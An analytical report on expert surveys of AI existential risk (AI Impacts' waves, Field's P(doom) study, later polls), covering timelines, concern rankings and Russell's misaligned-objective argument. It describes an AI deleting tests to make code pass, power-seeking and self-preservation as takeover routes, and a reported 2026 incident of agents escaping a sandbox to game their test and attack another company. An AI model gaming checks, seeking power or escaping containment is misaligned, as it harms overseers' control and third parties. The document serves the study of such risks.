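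These explanations do not fully answer thezvi. If the chart is sorted by the "extreme" answers, more researchers chose "extreme" for false information than for a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system, so some of them must have rated the catastrophe as less concerning than false information. He suggests two possible reasons. These researchers may express concern for social reasons, or they may think of superhuman machines when answering the HLMI questions and of ordinary AI products when answering the concern question. The second is easy to believe in so short a survey, and the thirty-year limit would make it more likely.

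### What the public answers could settle

Finding out whether respondents count misuse in their extinction estimates would require comparing each person's concern ratings with their estimate. The simplest way would be a table showing the average extinction estimate for each rating of the virus scenario, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". A second table would do the same for misaligned goals. In the first imaginary population above, the average estimate is 25 points higher among people seriously concerned about misaligned goals than among those who are not. In the second, the average does not vary with concern about misaligned goals, but it rises by 14 points with concern about dangerous groups.

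The scenario ratings can be cross-tabulated with the HLMI and extinction answers despite the random assignment of questions, because everyone who rated the scenarios also received the HLMI item and one of the extinction variants. If AI Impacts drew the two assignments independently, the public data include about 670 raters who answered the general extinction item and about 340 for each of the other two, enough to detect differences of the size in the examples. Neither the journal article nor AI Impacts' results page includes the cross-tabulation. thezvi suggested this kind of link between what people expect and what they worry about for the next survey.

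Simply comparing scenario ratings with extinction estimates could mislead, because some people worry about everything. Someone who rates all eleven scenarios "extreme" will probably also give a high chance of extinction, so concern about any scenario will seem to predict a high estimate. Comparing scenarios within each person avoids this problem. The analyst would compare the extinction estimates of respondents who rated the dangerous-groups scenario above the misaligned-goals scenario with those of respondents who did the reverse.

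The three extinction variants allow a sharper test of whether respondents count misuse in their extinction estimates. The test would use only respondents who are seriously concerned about dangerous groups but not about misaligned goals, and compare those randomly assigned the general item with those randomly assigned the loss-of-control item. If they count misuse, their general estimates should be clearly higher than their loss-of-control estimates. If the two are equal, either they see little extinction risk in misuse or the wording about loss of control raised their answers, as it seems to have done in the whole sample. If a third of those who rated the scenarios fit this description, about 225 of them would have answered the general item and 112 the loss-of-control item. If their answers vary as widely as everyone else's, the standard error of the difference would be about three points,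 so a gap of six points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Authoritarian control needs a separate comparison, between the general item and the HLMI item, because the HLMI item does not mention disempowerment. People who count a permanent dictatorship as disempowerment should give a higher answer on the general item than on the HLMI item, by a wider margin than others do. An analyst could check whether this holds among respondents who rated authoritarian control an "extreme" concern. The two items also differ in format, but that difference is the same for all respondents, so comparing groups would still be informative.

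Even a strong correlation between fear of engineered viruses and high extinction estimates would not prove that one explains the other, because a respondent might hold both views for a common reason, such as a low opinion of governments. To find out directly, AI Impacts would have to ask people to divide their overall extinction estimate among causes, which the 2023 questionnaire did not do.

### Human misuse or familiar dangers

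Taken at face value, the ranking suggests that AI researchers worry mainly about what people will do with AI. Several later, smaller studies suggest the same. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The concentration of power was among the concerns the interviewees raised most often. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers. Most of them saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

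A sensible argument for this view is that misuse can come earlier and needs fewer things to go wrong. A person with bad intentions can do harm with an AI system that works as its makers intended, while the misaligned-goals scenarios require a very powerful system and a failure to set its goals correctly.

Experts can worry more about how people will use AI and still take the risk from AI systems themselves seriously. In the Cybernews poll, 30.4% thought it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Both samples are small, and the interviews were about automated AI research, so the topic was bound to come up. Even so, the results show a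 gap in the AI Impacts list, since none of its eleven scenarios is about AI systems speeding up their own development. Respondents could raise that concern only in the "other" box, which more than nine in ten did not use.

It is also possible that the ranking mostly reflects what researchers could already see in October 2023. Deepfakes were in the news, and respondents could judge them a problem without a theory of future AI. The public gave much the same answer. Grace and colleagues cite a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in which 85% were concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, the most common worry in that poll. They also cite a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered American voters, in which about 80% considered misinformation an important concern. The figure among the AI researchers was 86%. If specialist knowledge had shaped the researchers' ranking, one might expect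 their top concern to differ from the public's.

When AI Impacts asked 671 of the researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet the researchers' most widespread worry, deepfakes, was also the public's. Both groups could be right, since deepfakes may be an obvious problem. But the overlap makes the 86% figure weaker evidence of expert judgement, because many respondents could have reached the same view without using their expertise.

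Familiarity explains only part of the order. 73% rated engineered viruses a serious concern, though these were no more visible in 2023 than misaligned superhuman systems. Bias in hiring software was far more visible but ranked lower. The view that researchers mainly fear deliberate human harm fits these ratings better, since a group would release a virus to hurt people, while bias in hiring software is not deliberate. An attack with a virus is also easier to imagine than a machine with the wrong goals, because epidemics and terrorists already exist.

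The most likely explanation combines these factors. Visibility and likelihood can explain why false information ranked first, while deliberate harm and severity help explain why viruses ranked high. Severity is nearly the only factor that would raise concern about the misaligned-goals scenarios. They were hard to picture and seemed distant to many respondents, and the seventh scenario counted only if it ended in catastrophe. A researcher could accept all of this and still think that a system with the wrong goals will probably be the cause if AI ever destroys humanity.

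## What experts expect AI systems to do, and how hard they think control will be

An AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe only if it behaves in certain ways and people fail to correct it. AI Impacts asked about both in 2023. It asked some respondents what leading AI systems will be like in 2043, some whether users in 2028 will understand a system's choices, and some how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals.

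### Eleven traits in 2043

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The traits covered, among other things, how capable, predictable and trustworthy the systems would be, and how easily users could get around their restrictions. Between 649 and 667 researchers rated each trait on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with "even chance" (40–60%) in the middle.

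Grace and colleagues report that 82.3% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, 81.4% that some would talk like a human expert on most topics, and 69.1% that some would frequently behave in ways that surprise people. Respondents agreed more on whether a trait was likely than on how likely it was, since neither "very likely" nor "very unlikely" received more than 55% of responses for any trait.

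Because the wording is "at least some", a researcher who expects nearly every system in 2043 to be predictable could still answer "very likely" if she expects one exception. The results therefore measure whether researchers think any system will have a trait, and give little indication of how common they expect it to be.

"Unexpected ways to achieve goals" also covers good and bad surprises. A system might find a shorter proof of a theorem, or it might delete a program's tests when told to make the program pass them. Both count towards the 82.3%, so the figure doesn't measure how many researchers expect trouble.

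"Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance", so at least half of the respondents called it unlikely or very unlikely, although Grace and colleagues stress that there was no consensus. This result is more informative than the others because the question set a low bar. These respondents doubted that even one leading system would act this way by 2043.

### Why attaining power matters

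A slightly wrong goal in an AI system is an ordinary fault as long as people can notice it, switch the system off and try again. Humanity is disempowered only if people permanently lose that ability, and an AI system that gathers power could take it from them.

Power here means things like money, computing capacity, access to other machines and influence over people. These are useful for almost any goal. A system that manages a company's deliveries could plan better with more computers, and it can't deliver anything after somebody switches it off. So even without any hostility towards people, it could have a reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off. If it succeeds, nobody can correct the original mistake in its goal.

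For this reason, Grace and colleagues call the trait "arguably the most sinister" of the eleven. They cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who made the trait central to his argument that AI could be an existential danger.

### Doubting power-seeking and still giving 5% to extinction

Someone can call power-seeking unlikely and still give extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance. "Unlikely" meant 10–40%. If a respondent puts the chance of a power-seeking system at 25%, and the chance that it would permanently defeat human control at 20%, the result is

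0.25 × 0.20 = 5%

which is the 2023 median on the general extinction item. This respondent doubts the mechanism, yet it accounts for all of her estimate. The same explanation doesn't work as well for someone who answered "very unlikely". If he puts power-seeking at 5%, he would have to consider disaster certain once it happened.

He may be thinking of a later date, since the trait question was about 2043 and the general extinction item had no time limit.

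He may also expect people to give power to AI systems that never try to get it. A government or company could automate one decision after another until nobody understands the whole system well enough to take back control. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a nonprofit focused on large-scale AI risks, describes such a handover in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Deliberate misuse is another possibility, since people can misuse even a fully obedient system.

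The wording of the trait may also have led some people to reject it. "Take actions to attain power" can suggest a machine that wants power for its own sake. A researcher who finds that absurd could reject the trait but still expect a system to acquire extra computers because they help with its task, which is the behaviour Carlsmith is worried about.

As with the concern ratings, the public survey data could narrow down these explanations. If respondents who doubt that AI will seek power give much lower estimates on the loss-of-control item than other respondents do, then respondents probably see power-seeking as the main way of losing control. If the two groups give similar estimates, respondents probably have the handover or a later date in mind.

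In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Smartmania reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and outwit it. The agents clearly pursued a goal in an unexpected way and gained unauthorized access to do so, but one incident cannot show how often AI systems will do this.

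### Whether users will know a system's reasons

People are more likely to catch a system pursuing the wrong goal if they can find out why it does what it does. AI Impacts asked 912 researchers whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's particular choice. It defined knowing the true reasons as the system correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, whether or not the decision is right.

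According to Grace and colleagues, 26% answered "very unlikely" (below 10%) and 35% "unlikely" (10–40%), so 61% were pessimistic. 20% gave even odds, 15% said "likely" and 5% said "very likely". The AI Impacts results page lists 5% for "very unlikely", but its figures add up to only 80%, so the journal article's 26% is almost certainly right.

One of the eleven traits for 2043 was that systems "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was "even chance", one step higher than for 2028. The change in wording could explain this rise even if respondents expected no progress, because the 2028 question concerned typical systems, whereas for 2043 a single trustworthy system would be enough. Even on that easier test, at least half of respondents put the chance at 60% or lower.

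Poor explanations make several kinds of harm harder to detect. Grace and colleagues mention examples ranging from unjust biases to capable systems that hide harmful aims. A researcher who worries only about biased hiring software could therefore give the same answer as one who worries about deception by a superhuman machine.

Developers can also limit what an AI system has access to without being able to explain its behavior, just as a bank can limit what a clerk may spend without knowing what the clerk is thinking. But someone has to foresee what to forbid, and more than four in five of the trait raters expected some systems to find approaches that people had not foreseen. Together, the two results describe conditions in which a wrong goal could go unnoticed, but they do not show that respondents expect wrong goals.

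### Russell's argument

To ask about AI systems' goals, AI Impacts showed respondents a short version, reproduced on its results page, of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell writes that the danger comes from a system's ability to make high-quality decisions, not from consciousness. He defines a decision's quality as how well its expected outcome serves the system's utility function, a formal statement of what the system should achieve.

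He warns that the utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He also warns that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire physical and computational resources, because doing so helps it succeed in its task.

Russell then describes a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about some of them.

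For example, suppose a system divides 100 units of water between fields, which get *f*, and a river, which keeps *r*, so that *f* + *r* = 100. People care about both, but they ask only for the largest harvest, which grows with *f*. Here *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. The system sets *f* to 100 and *r* to 0, and the river runs dry, because the objective doesn't include the river and any water left there would reduce the harvest. If people had asked it to maximise *f* × *r*, it would have given each 50 units.

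The repair is easy with two variables, but with thousands, nobody can list everything that matters, and a system that protects itself from interference may prevent a second attempt. Russell writes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and compares the result to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

AI Impacts then asked three questions about the problem, with these results in 2023:

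| | Is it an important problem? (1,322 answers) | How hard is it compared with other problems in AI? (1,274) | How valuable is work on it today compared with other problems in AI? (1,321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest answer | Among the most important in the field: 13% | Much harder: 21% | Much more valuable: 9% |
| Second | Very important: 41% | Harder: 36% | More valuable: 22% |
| Middle | Moderately important: 32% | As hard: 30% | As valuable: 39% |
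| Fourth | Not important: 9% | Easier: 10% | Less valuable: 22% |
| Lowest | Not a real problem: 5% | Much easier: 3% | Much less valuable: 8% |

Of the respondents, 54% consider the problem at least very important, and 57% consider it harder than other problems in AI. But they are almost evenly divided on the value of working on it, with 31% choosing an answer above the middle option and 30% choosing one below it.

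Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 gave similar answers, and that researchers have come to see the problem as more important, urgent and difficult since 2016. Researchers thus took one route to catastrophe more seriously, but their median estimate for extremely bad outcomes from HLMI stayed at 5% over the same period. They may have expected more effort on the problem to offset its difficulty, or they may never have derived the 5% from a particular route.

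### Important, hard and no more valuable to work on

Respondents could consistently call Russell's problem very important and say that work on it is no more valuable than other work, because most answers to the importance question did not compare it with other problems. A researcher may consider many problems in AI very important, including the one she works on. Only the top answer ranked Russell's problem against the rest of the field, and 13% chose it, close to the 9% who called work on the problem much more valuable.

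Difficulty also lowers the value of an extra year's work. Roughly,

value of a year's work = value of a full solution × share of the solution that a year's work achieves

If solving Russell's problem were three times as valuable as solving a typical AI problem, but a year's work on it made only a third as much progress, a year's work on either problem would be equally valuable. On this reading, the problem being "harder" helps explain why experts rated work on it "as valuable" as work on other problems.

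The word "today" matters too. Someone who expects dangerous systems to be decades away and to work on different principles from present ones might prefer to wait until researchers know what they are dealing with. The objection is that a hard problem may take those decades to solve. Respondents who accept that objection should have answered "more valuable", and 31% gave that answer.

One person could therefore consistently give all three answers, but the published percentages don't show how many did. At least 11% of respondents must have called the problem both very important and harder than other problems (54 + 57 − 100). Anywhere from none to all of the 30% who thought work on it less valuable could also have called it very important.

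In the same survey, 70% of 1,329 respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now. The share was 49% in 2016 and had already reached 68% by 2022, so most of the change came before the release of ChatGPT. A researcher could want much more safety research without putting Russell's problem first, because AI Impacts defined it as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, with examples such as policy research and making algorithms easier to interpret. Wanting more safety research than there is now is also a weaker demand than ranking it above other work in the field.

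None of these answers is a forecast that control will fail. A problem can be harder than others in AI and still be solved in time, and a failure of control can do much less harm than extinction. Two people who both answer "much harder" may put the overall risk at 1% and 50% because the person who says 1% expects developers to hold back a system they cannot control.

### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents

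ESPAI did not ask people why they were worried or unworried. Severin Field tried to find out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is a common name for the headline estimate. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 personal contacts and the safety researchers on his fellowship programme in Cambridge.

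He drew nine statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews, and asked respondents to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the nine formed two groups of correlated beliefs, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

| Statement | Group | Agree | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) | Safety researchers (mean) |
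|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Tool | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Tool | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | Tool | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
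| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Academics and safety researchers differ by only 0.36 points on whether such drives will emerge, but by 1.64 points on whether people can always turn a misbehaving system off. If these averages are representative, they disagree more about whether anyone can stop advanced systems than about what those systems will try to do. The names of the two groups combine these questions, even though a person can expect an AI system to have drives and also expect the off switch to work.

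In Field's survey, 51% expected "sufficiently advanced" AI systems to have drives for self-preservation and control, which also contrasts with the low rating for power-seeking in ESPAI. Field's statement gave no date, so the two results are compatible if researchers expect such systems after 2043.

Field found correlations between beliefs, but many of his respondents must have held a mix of them. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both. These views are consistent, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites Field for "two polarized camps", one with a low P(doom) and one with a high one. Field reports no probabilities of catastrophe from his respondents, so his results cannot establish a link between their beliefs and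 P(doom).

The 77% may also have had different kinds of catastrophe in mind. When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Someone with that view could agree that researchers should be concerned while rejecting everything in Russell's argument.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the doubts

Field's explanation is that many sceptics do not know AI safety research. He asked respondents how well they knew several technical terms, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Russell's point about resources is an example of this. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

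Among respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but this contradicts his own figures, in which at least 37% knew a little or more. For scalable oversight, 58% had at most heard the name, and 33% had at most heard the name of the AI alignment problem, the general problem of making AI systems reliably pursue human values. But 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine-learning theory, so some of the unfamiliarity may reflect how specialised the field is.

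Respondents who knew more tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the others. The familiar group had only about 25 members, so those who agreed were only three or four people. Knowledge of instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief.

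Even this weak link may come largely from the safety researchers. Their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were very probably seven of them. They came mostly from one fellowship programme, knew the terms best and were far less likely to call the risks overstated. If their familiarity scores were two and a half points higher than everyone else's on the 0 to 4 scale, that difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2. Field could check this by repeating the calculation without them.

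The direction of causation is also uncertain here, as it was for the ESPAI respondents who had thought more about AI risk. 51% expected AI systems to have self-preservation drives, though most respondents barely knew the term for that idea, so people can evidently reach the belief without having read the literature.

Field also ran an experiment in which respondents read one of four passages, including one by Russell and, as a baseline, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Field concludes that people hold robust worldviews that new arguments rarely shift. That may be right, but respondents spent only a few minutes reading, and only 87 continued past that point. With about 22 people per passage, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

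Field acknowledges that self-selection is a further problem. His industry group of about 14 people is also a poor guide to the leading AI companies. When Field and colleagues later interviewed researchers from those companies and from universities, the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI capabilities. In the 2025 survey, by contrast, industry respondents were slightly more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

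## When experts expect human-level AI, and how fast they think change will follow

Researchers who agree about how AI systems might go wrong can still disagree about when, which affects how long they think people have to solve problems like Russell's. If experts gave different overall risk estimates only because they expected HLMI at different times, they would disagree less than it seems. In every wave of its survey, AI Impacts has asked experts when they expect HLMI.

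### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, someone might put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to these points, which gives that person's probability for every other year. The curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set how early and how steeply it climbs.

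They then average the curves year by year. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI arrives by year *t*, the group's probability is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

and the published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 52% and 8%. The average is 50%, so 2045 becomes the group's date, although one of the three thinks HLMI very unlikely by then.

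Respondents' answers also varied widely. The uncertainty band around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to converging views. Many respondents were aware of the disagreement. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% of 671 answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

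Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls. One is how to treat people who answer "never". In 2023 the team counted this answer as 100 million years, which keeps a person's curve close to zero for any date of interest. If a tenth of respondents answered "never" throughout, the average among the rest would have to reach 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 56% before the average for the whole group reached 50%.

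A gamma curve always approaches 100%, even for a respondent who gave only 5%, 10% and 15% for the three years she was asked about. Any date beyond the last of those years therefore depends partly on the analysts' choice of curve.

### Two definitions, about seventy years apart

AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor. Labor counts as fully automated when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year in which the averaged forecast curve reaches a 50% probability. The figures for the newest wave come from Portfolio.

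| Wave | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* put full automation 122 years away, in 2138. Grace and colleagues later gave the date as 2136 for the same survey wave.

The 2023 forecasts put full automation 69 years after HLMI, but it should arrive no later than HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon or lawyer does. Full automation might come soon after HLMI if an occupation is somehow more than its tasks. Random groups of 1,714 and 774 people answered the two questions, so a difference in who answered can't explain a gap that large.

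Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question assumes that scientific work continues without major disruption. Before the full-automation question, respondents also had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. HLMI logically includes that last occupation too, but the HLMI question does not prompt respondents to think of it.

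Grace and colleagues also suggest, from testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The answers about which occupation would be automated last give this only limited support. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many respondents evidently expected intellectual work, including their own, to take longest to automate. Another suggestion is that people read full automation as machines replacing workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility, a misreading that could easily add decades to their estimates.

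Some of the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation probably comes from the curves fitted to respondents' answers. The 2023 forecast put full automation 93 years away, but respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years were asked about at most 50 years ahead, so the analysts had to extrapolate from their answers. The HLMI forecast of 24 years fell within the range of the questions.

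The date at which a forecast reaches 50% is also less stable when the probability rises slowly. In the 2023 average, the probability of HLMI rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about 2 percentage points a year. The probability of full automation rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. A small change in opinion should therefore move the full-automation date about four times as far as the HLMI date. Between 2022 and 2023, the full-automation date moved 48 years and the HLMI date moved 13, a ratio of 3.7. The ratio in the newest wave is 3.6. The large swings in the full-automation column need not mean that researchers changed their minds more about jobs than about tasks.

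A third method gave a date much closer to the one for HLMI. AI Impacts asked researchers what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. An answer of 20% after five years implies 5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 20 more years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. This method ignores acceleration, which 60% of respondents reported in their areas, but it also projects an easier milestone, since one area can reach human level long before all of them do.

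### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In 2023 the HLMI date also depended on whether respondents were asked for probabilities or years. One group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and their averaged curve reached 50% after 34 years. The other group gave the years by which they expected the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their averaged curve reached 50% after 17 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The combined figure is 24 years rather than the midpoint of 25.5 because they average probabilities instead of dates.

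One likely reason is that sceptics have to express their doubt differently in the two formats. A sceptic in the first group can put a low probability on all three years, but one in the second group has to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely, or write "never". The years in the question may also influence what respondents consider a reasonable answer. Someone who is asked about 40 years may spread their probabilities over four decades, while someone who picks their own years may think in shorter steps.

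This 17-year framing effect is larger than the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023, but it can't have produced that change, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years and found a clear shift within the fixed-probability group alone. Even the later 2023 figure, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

### How quickly change follows HLMI

If AI systems improve slowly after HLMI, people have time to notice a wrong goal and correct it. AI Impacts therefore asks what happens next, and about 280 to 300 people answered each item in 2023. These are the medians:

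| Item | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The intelligence-explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

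The argument in the last row is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements to those systems speed up further research, including research on AI. This loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

The medians are fairly consistent with each other. A constant yearly chance that gives 20% after two years gives 1 − 0.8^2.5 ≈ 43% after five, which is within the "about even" band that respondents chose for the argument. It would give 96% after thirty years, and the lower median of 80% allows for the possibility that the explosion never comes.

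Respondents also thought explosive progress more likely than vastly superhuman AI. Someone whose estimates matched both thirty-year medians would give at least a 20% chance to a technological explosion driven by machines that are not vastly better than people. The 10% item is probably the most relevant to the danger Russell describes, because in that scenario developers would have two years or less between machines that match people and machines that far surpass them. The typical respondent thinks this is unlikely, but more likely than extinction or something comparable, which she gives a 5% chance.

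### How much of the risk falls within a century

Respondents asked about the next 100 years gave a mean risk of 14.4%, while those asked without a time limit gave 16.2%. If the two groups are comparable, respondents expect about 89% of the risk (14.4 / 16.2) to fall before 2123. Because of sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from about three quarters to all of it.

The 89% result does not fit the idea that catastrophe can come only after full automation of labor. The averaged curve for that milestone reached 50% only in 2116. If every respondent expected full automation eventually, and thought it equally dangerous whenever it came, not much more than half of the risk could fall within the century. The HLMI date is easier to reconcile with the 89%. A commenter on *‘high level machine intelligence’ (HLMI) and ‘full automation of labor’ (FAOL)*, a forum thread about the 2023 survey,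 argued that AI could kill everyone before anybody observes either milestone, which would also fit the figure better.

Answers to this question also suggest that timing can explain only a little of the disagreement between respondents. If many of those with low estimates expected dangerous AI after 2123, their answers would be much higher without the time limit. But the median was the same either way, and the share giving at least 10% was only six percentage points higher without the limit. Distant dates may account for that increase, but not for the difference between a researcher who answers 1% and one who answers 30%.

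### Earlier dates and a steady risk

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 37 years to 24. The median risk estimate stayed the same on every question AI Impacts asked in both surveys, and the mean fell by five percentage points on the HLMI question.

A 5% risk estimate may be consistent with expecting human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in either 2047 or 2060, because neither the HLMI item nor the general item specifies a fixed period. The 2019 survey led by Baobao Zhang also suggests that timelines and risk estimates are only loosely linked. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that newly contacted researchers put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2060, the same year as in the 2022 wave, but the median for "extremely bad" was 2% instead of 5%. The 2019 survey's definition of HLMI was easier to meet, since it covered almost all economically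 relevant tasks, not every task.

The date should matter, because preparation takes time. Most respondents called Russell's problem harder than other problems in AI, so losing a third of the time to solve it ought to worry them. But the effect might be modest. If each decade of preparation cut the risk by a tenth, losing 13 years would raise an estimate of 15.7% to about 18%. Only 149 people answered the general item in 2022, so chance could have hidden a rise of that size. But chance could not have turned such a rise into the five-point fall on the HLMI item.

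Opposite reactions to earlier HLMI could also cancel out. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 38% a faster rate and 27% the current rate. If the first group saw earlier HLMI as bad news and the second saw it as good news, the average might not change. The question is only a rough guide, since someone may want faster progress for new medicines and still think it adds to the danger.

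Rounding can keep a median at 5% while opinions shift, but it explains less here because the means on the extinction questions barely moved either.

The remaining possibility is that respondents answer the questions about dates and risk separately. thezvi called the 2023 survey "full of contradictions", and the dates give good reason to take this seriously. If a researcher's date for human-level AI depends heavily on whether the question is about "tasks" or "occupations", she has no settled date on which to base a risk estimate.

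Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others and gave higher median risks, which is some evidence that earlier dates go with higher risk estimates. But these respondents differ from the others in many ways, any of which could affect both answers. A better test would use the public data to compare each person's HLMI date with their extinction estimate, separately for the two question formats. About 400 people should have answered both the HLMI question and the 100-year item. Those who expect HLMI late should give clearly lower estimates on that item, and if they don't, the two answers are only weakly connected.

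### Whether the newest wave breaks the pattern

In December 2024 the forecast dates and the risk estimates moved together for the first time. The HLMI date came forward by five years and the full automation date by 18. On the general item, the previously steady median rose to 10% and the mean rose by about two percentage points.

This is weak evidence that earlier dates cause higher estimates. If they did, risk estimates should have risen more in 2023, when the dates changed more, but they did not rise that year. Researchers also did not become more worried about everything. According to Portfolio, the share seriously concerned about false information fell from 86% to 83%, and the share concerned about manipulated public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. The shares who want faster and slower progress are now equal at 34% each, and support for "much slower" has risen from 5% to 9%. Some researchers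 may now see speed itself as part of the danger, but a one-year change in such a small group could have many causes.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 looks more like the older pattern. According to Playtech, 22.3% of respondents said that artificial general intelligence already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026) reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is close to the 41% on the 100-year item in 2023, when respondents still expected HLMI to be a generation away. The comparison is loose because the Cybernews sample was small and the poll defined general intelligence as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is far less demanding than HLMI.

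### What later events imply for the dates

Some respondents to the Cybernews poll think general intelligence already exists, though more than half of the sample thought that reaching it would require a fundamental breakthrough. Progress on software tasks is easier to check. METR, a research group, measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by the hours a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task any system could complete with 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the starting point of the forecast was already under revision.

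In the same survey, the median expert expected an AI system to manage eight-hour tasks at that success rate in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Superforecasters had given much lower extinction estimates than AI experts in the XPT, so people who expect fast progress do not always expect catastrophe.

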